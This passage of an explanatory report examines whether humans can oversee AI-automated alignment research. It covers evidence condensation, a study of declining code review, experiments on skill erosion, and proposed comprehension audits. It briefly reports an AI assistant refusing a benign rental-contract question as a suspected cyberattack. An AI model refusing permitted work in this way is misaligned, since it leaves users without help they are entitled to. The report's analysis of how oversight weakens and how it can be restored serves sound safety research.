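Laboratories could also try to improve human judgement directly. They could select and train judges more carefully, or require agents to point out the most important decisions in their work. They could use structured discussions such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that these measures will not be enough, because human judgement is itself limited.

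### Training agents on easier tasks

A laboratory could instead train agents on tasks that people can grade, and hope the agents also become good at tasks that people can't. Suppose it wants an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. It might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since the laboratory already knows those results. To predict them well, the agent might have to learn a lot about what makes models behave honestly.

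But if the existing tests measure the wrong kind of lie, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. The laboratory also can't measure how well the agent's skill carries over to designing experiments unless it can judge the designs, which is the original problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory that predicts how well skills carry over, or they could use something like debate to judge the harder task. If debate worked well enough for that, the easier task would mainly be a way to make training cheaper.

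People can easily judge most writing, so developers have been able to train AI models on it directly. The fact that models already write well therefore doesn't show that skill carries over to fuzzy tasks.

Irving's doubts come partly from experience. In about 2022, he worked at DeepMind on a model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After his team also trained it on poetry, it would write racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but thought laboratories were relying too much on this. He said that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently refused to answer a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. These are only anecdotes, and neither involves research.

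Irving's larger worry is that all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. People can usually tell whether a model's work is good before that point, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving says he and Amodei already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected a model trained on enough good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew.

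### Condensing and mapping the evidence

People who can't check 1,000 papers might be able to check five that contain the same information. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent should regularly produce a few new pieces of research meant to capture the findings of a larger body of work. A laboratory would score these pieces by how accurately a second agent, given nothing else, could predict the conclusions of the original papers.

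This differs from asking an agent to pick the five most important papers, which would mean trusting its opinion of what matters. But the score rewards a faithful account of the original research, even if that research is wrong. If the ten papers about the model share a false assumption, the condensed version will probably contain it too, but a person could read the whole condensed version and might notice the assumption.

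Safety engineers have proposed mapping such links with Bayesian belief networks. In these diagrams, arrows show which facts affect others, and each link has a probability attached. In the ten-paper example, the network would have one box for whether the model is safe, one for whether the shared assumption is true, and ten for the results. Arrows would run from the first two boxes to each result, and a program could calculate the correct odds of 5 to 1.

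To include the assumption in a belief network, someone would have to know about it and estimate how likely it is to be false. The odds depend almost entirely on that estimate. They are 2 to 1 if the probability is 50%, and 50 to 1 if it is 2%. A belief network lets people see the estimate and argue about it, but doesn't improve it.

A participant in the online discussion had tried building a simpler tool for the same purpose. It shows which assumptions and datasets several projects share, so a researcher can see, for example, that one bad dataset would invalidate three results. The participant hadn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working.

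To test any of these remedies, researchers need hard questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either sandwiching or using research completed too recently to be in a model's training data. Older models would allow more tests of the second kind, because more research has appeared since their training ended. They also suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of linked events, which would directly show whether the agents can combine linked evidence. These tests would show how often an agent is wrong on questions that people have settled, but it might be wrong more often on questions they haven't.

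### Will people catch the errors in time?

Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, he argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They don't need to align a superintelligence directly. They should be able to understand the AI's work because it will be in their own field. He expects models to improve gradually, so laboratories can improve their safeguards along the way.

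Leike bases this partly on the previous year's progress. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better aligned in November 2025 than Claude Opus 4 had been in May, as measured by automated audits like those run with Petri, though he calls this measure very imperfect. Fairly simple changes to training had also reduced one kind of misbehaviour to almost zero. Carlsmith's view that people can judge empirical alignment research reasonably well gives this approach some support.

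Leike also suggests that agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, keeping the most interesting results and repeating those experiments many times. Repetition would remove results that were only luck, but it wouldn't expose a false assumption that the experiments share. In the example, repeating all ten experiments under the same assumption would leave the odds at about 5 to 1.

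Leike says that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He and Bowkis and colleagues agree about what remains unsolved, but they disagree about how much depends on solving it. Leike thinks progress is measurable in many areas of alignment research, and that decisions based on taste take up very little of researchers' time. A commenter replied that every part of the work involves judgement, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate the judgement and check it. The commenter's point seems stronger for an overall assessment, because deciding what counts as a lie may take only an afternoon but can determine how months of experiments are interpreted.

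Another objection, from a commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' post, is that people won't be so easily convinced, because they already give less weight to work they have delegated. They will know that some AI research is bad without knowing which, so they will discount all of it. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main problem is wasted research, and overconfidence is less of a danger.

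People will probably discount AI research, but they will find it hard to discount it by the right amount. In the ten-paper example, a reader who treated each good result as favouring safety by 1.17 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 would reach the correct odds of 5 to 1. With 100 such papers, the same discount would give odds of nearly 10 million to 1, although the correct odds would still be 5 to 1.

A commenter who tests AI systems that control physical machines thought part of the problem was easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered. This replaces one large judgement with many smaller checks, and people can add to the list when they discover something missing. The commenter acknowledged that the method doesn't help combine linked evidence and can't show whether a test measures alignment.

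Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its own alignment research. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, proposes using both theory and experiments to screen out false progress, and having models from different families check one another's work. In the ten papers' terms, this is an attempt to make the evidence depend on several unrelated assumptions instead of one. The theories will describe only simplified cases, so even a formal proof will need experiments to support it. The founders cite the paper on automated alignment and say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AI systems are scheming.

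## How much must people understand of the research they approve?

People have to approve the research behind a laboratory's evidence, but some staff at the leading laboratories say they now read little of what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues collected several such statements. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that the staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. roon estimated that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, said that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

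These remarks come from a handful of people, so they don't show how common the experience is. Bodkin and colleagues looked for numbers in open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed what.

### Fewer comments per line

The study covers 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. When programmers propose a change to a project, colleagues can review it and comment on particular lines. The researchers looked at changes that were reviewed and accepted, and counted the comments per thousand lines of code from people other than the change's author.

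| Accepted changes | Share that another person reviewed | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, ordinary accounts | 77–78% | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI use detected | 79% | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI use detected | 71% | 1.44 |
| June 2026, very high-volume accounts | 20% | 0.80 |

The last row covers accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in at least one quarter of the study. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of the changes these accounts submitted.

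Reviewers still look at most changes from ordinary accounts, but they comment only about half as often per line as before, mostly because the changes are longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. A reviewer who makes slightly fewer comments on a much longer change is probably examining it less closely, unless the extra lines don't need reading. Some may not need reading, because the count includes automatically generated files.

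The study can't show that AI caused the decline. It detects AI from traces, such as a signature that a coding tool leaves in a project's records, and many tools leave none. The 17% of changes with such traces is therefore a minimum estimate of AI use, and the rest probably include a good deal of AI-written code. Some of the drop for high-volume accounts also comes from new projects entering the sample. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of those accounts' changes in June 2026.

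Comments are also only a rough sign of understanding. Reviewers can understand a change and have nothing to add, or leave minor comments on code they don't follow. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems right for open-source projects. The laboratories publish no comparable figures for their own code.

### How supervision can erode skill

A reviewer with less time can still be a good one, but a greater worry is that people who stop doing research will lose the ability to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983). According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), she pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it and step in when the automation fails, but deprives them of the experience they need to do so.

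Her argument fits Kahneman and Klein's view that reliable hunches take practice with feedback. If agents investigate the suspicious results, the next generation of researchers won't get that practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that laboratories may also employ fewer researchers, and that those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code needed to find errors.

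In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this argument in a randomised experiment. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the total (the paper gives 17%). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the people without AI had to fix more errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

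Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who just had it write the code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find or check for errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who scored higher may have been better learners to begin with.

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The survey *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial with 187 dental students, in which those who trained with ChatGPT as well as videos scored 0.67 standard deviations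 higher on an unaided test of operative skill. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) also report a benefit in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were largest among people who asked the assistant to explain things, and people who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People can build skill by using AI as a tutor, but having it do the work can prevent them from acquiring that skill. A laboratory that rewards its staff for output encourages them to have AI do the work.

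None of these trials included experienced AI researchers. They mostly show what people fail to learn in an hour or a few weeks, whereas Bainbridge also worried about experts losing skills they already had. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites studies of this loss in safety-critical work. A laboratory could look for such losses by giving its researchers flawed experiments to diagnose without AI, then repeating the test every six months.

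### A minimum level of understanding

If understanding declines, a laboratory needs to know how much it can afford to lose. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least that people must understand about a task for their oversight to mean anything. They name three abilities that a supervisor must keep:

- Verification is the ability to test an AI's output, for example by finding an unsupported step in a fluent argument.
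- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind a result under time pressure, without an AI's summary.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that the evidence is missing or too uncertain, and to stop.

Strength in one kind of understanding can't make up for weakness in another. The head of the safety team might be able to explain exactly how the lie-detecting probe works and still not notice that the paper provides no evidence about future models.

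Lin and colleagues don't expect supervisors to be able to do all the work by hand. A software engineer can forget a language's syntax but must still know what the program assumes and how it could fail. Institutions should check this periodically with drills that take the AI away, such as asking an engineer to diagnose a planted bug. If people fail, the institution should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone else.

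The paper argues that oversight collapses suddenly once supervisors' understanding falls below the threshold. While everything works, the AI makes up for what its supervisors no longer know, so the gap appears only when something goes wrong and they have to work out why. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally. Even if oversight declines gradually as understanding does, a laboratory could still set a minimum level of understanding, much as an exam has a pass mark.

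### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for AI laboratories. Lin's drills test whether a person is fit for a role, while a comprehension audit tests whether a team understands a particular piece of its own work. A capable engineer who approved an agent's experiment without reading it could pass the drills and fail the audit.

Each audit covers one contribution, meaning any piece of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new training method. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much the AI did.

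1. The auditors choose a contribution. They pick some at random and others because of their importance or a warning sign, such as a team that produces three times as much code with fewer review comments.
2. They study its code, experiments and decision records without telling the team.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so the team has little time to catch up on work it never understood.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they did and why. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after they had approved the work.
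5. The auditors grade the team's understanding and write a report.
6. The team can ask for corrections and then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator or an internal body.

The auditors expect more understanding of some matters than of others. For the invented probe paper, the three tiers might look like this.

| Required understanding | What it covers | What the team might have to explain |
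|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, code and process | How the agent split the data and how many probes it fitted |
| Familiarity | Findings and analysis of results | What the 96% measures and which results looked odd |
| Limited | Model internals and the causes of a model's behaviour | Only as much as the field knows about why the probe works |

No single person has to understand everything, but each important part of the contribution needs at least one team member who can answer questions about it. If nobody understands an important part, the contribution fails. If the gap is in a less important part, the contribution gets a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it. It may also get a conditional pass if the gap opened because the person who knew the answer left the company.

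After a failed audit, the team must pause the contribution, and the laboratory may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and must withdraw affected systems. The pause stays in place during an appeal. The review board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second one. Failing an audit should not affect anyone's performance review, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

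Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with a fictional team whose software ranks training runs and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes runs that end early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore come first, and nobody present knows whether one ever has. The contribution fails, although people had reviewed every change to the code and all its automated tests had passed.

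### What twenty audits can find

A laboratory can't hold a meeting about everything its agents produce. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors choose *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 20 audits have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. It takes 22 audits to reach 90% and 44 to reach 99%. If only 5% would fail, 20 audits have a 64% chance of finding one.

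These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 70% of them, the chance with 20 audits falls from 88% to 77%.

Random audits can find some failures while missing most of them. If a laboratory makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 100 would fail an audit, 20 random audits find two of those on average and miss the other 98. Random audits can therefore show that a laboratory is losing control of its research, but auditors can't rely on them to check the one paper a release depends on, so they would have to choose that paper deliberately.

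The formula is a partial answer to the objection that audits will take too much work as output grows. If the share of failures stays the same, 20 audits are as likely to find a failure among 10,000 contributions as among 1,000. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the auditors' induction. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, and the number will rise if contributions get bigger.

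But the laboratory's 150 hours cover little more than the meetings. They don't include the time its researchers would need to read and understand their agents' work to pass, and that time will grow as the agents produce more. This is likely to be by far the largest burden, and the one competing laboratories will be most tempted to avoid.

### Understanding a result that is wrong

A team can understand its research thoroughly and still be wrong. Alfred Kempe would surely have passed an exam on his proof of the four-colour theorem, even though the proof was wrong.

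Bodkin and colleagues accept this, as their second fictional example shows. An engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, runs the test again and reports only the second result. When questioned, the engineer admits not knowing the cause and can't justify leaving out the first run. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because it knows what it did. By the same standard, the inventors of the probe could pass even if their agent had fitted three hundred probes and reported the best, as long as they knew this and said so.

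Grading this way makes sense because, if mistakes counted as failures, teams would have an incentive to hide them, and a high failure rate could mean either poor science or a loss of understanding. The safety team would also learn from the audit report about the three hundred probes, which were not mentioned in the paper. But the laboratory needs someone else to decide whether the result is right.

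A laboratory could also test directly whether its reviewers catch errors. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check this. An inspector can go through a checklist, confirming, for instance, that the overseers have had adequate training. Or researchers can have the overseers monitor a system for a set time and count how many faulty outputs they catch. The second method costs more, but it measures the ability a laboratory depends on.

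Another objection is that nobody fully understands how large neural networks work. The limited tier therefore requires no more understanding than the field has, since otherwise every team would fail. But this lets a team pass even if nobody knows why its probe separates true answers from false ones, or whether the method will work on the next model. For safety research, these may be the most important questions about the paper. An audit can at least show whether the team knows that it can't answer them, which is close to what Lin and colleagues mean by boundary awareness.

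Teams might also cheat. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers eventually switched to a platform that let them record participants' screens. A live conversation makes cheating harder, particularly when the auditor follows up on unexpected answers.

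The main weakness of comprehension audits is that nobody has tried them at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues want a pilot to show that two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it would be unclear whether the laboratory understood its work or the audit had failed to detect ignorance. Including a few teams that admit they never read their agents' code would help, since a useful audit should fail them.

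### Who could conduct the examinations?

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors who are as technically qualified as experts in the subject and who spend about two weeks learning how the laboratory works. The auditor in the first fictional example had to think to ask about unfinished runs, then recognise that the code contradicted the answer. Someone with only interactional expertise might have accepted the team leader's fluent explanation. Auditors can use AI to prepare but must be able to conduct the meeting and defend the grade themselves, so they face some of the same temptations as the people they examine.

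In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic called for governments to require this. That would give auditors most of the access they need. But neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, and METR's later assessment of Anthropic was about the pace of progress.

Existing audit standards don't fill the gap either. Both companies hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether a company has the right management processes, not what its researchers know. The most extensive scheme that Bodkin and colleagues found, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, would give outside auditors months of access and let them interview staff about how the processes work in practice, but it wouldn't examine anyone's understanding. Nuclear regulators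 do examine the people who operate reactors, but reactors rest on well-understood physics, so examiners know what a correct answer is.

Laws could increase demand for auditors. In 2026, Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which provides for outside audits. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. However, an auditor can meet a legal requirement for independence without being able to follow a training experiment, and a registry does not by itself produce more auditors.

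Few organisations can examine frontier AI in technical depth. Those that can are new, and most depend on laboratories' voluntary cooperation, which gives them a reason to avoid failing anyone. Many of the people best able to question a team about its training methods already work for the team's own laboratory or a competitor. A laboratory could begin by using its own researchers as examiners, as long as they examined only work in which they had no part. They would need little preparation and would notice when a team was bluffing, but their managers might be waiting for the release that a failing grade would stop.
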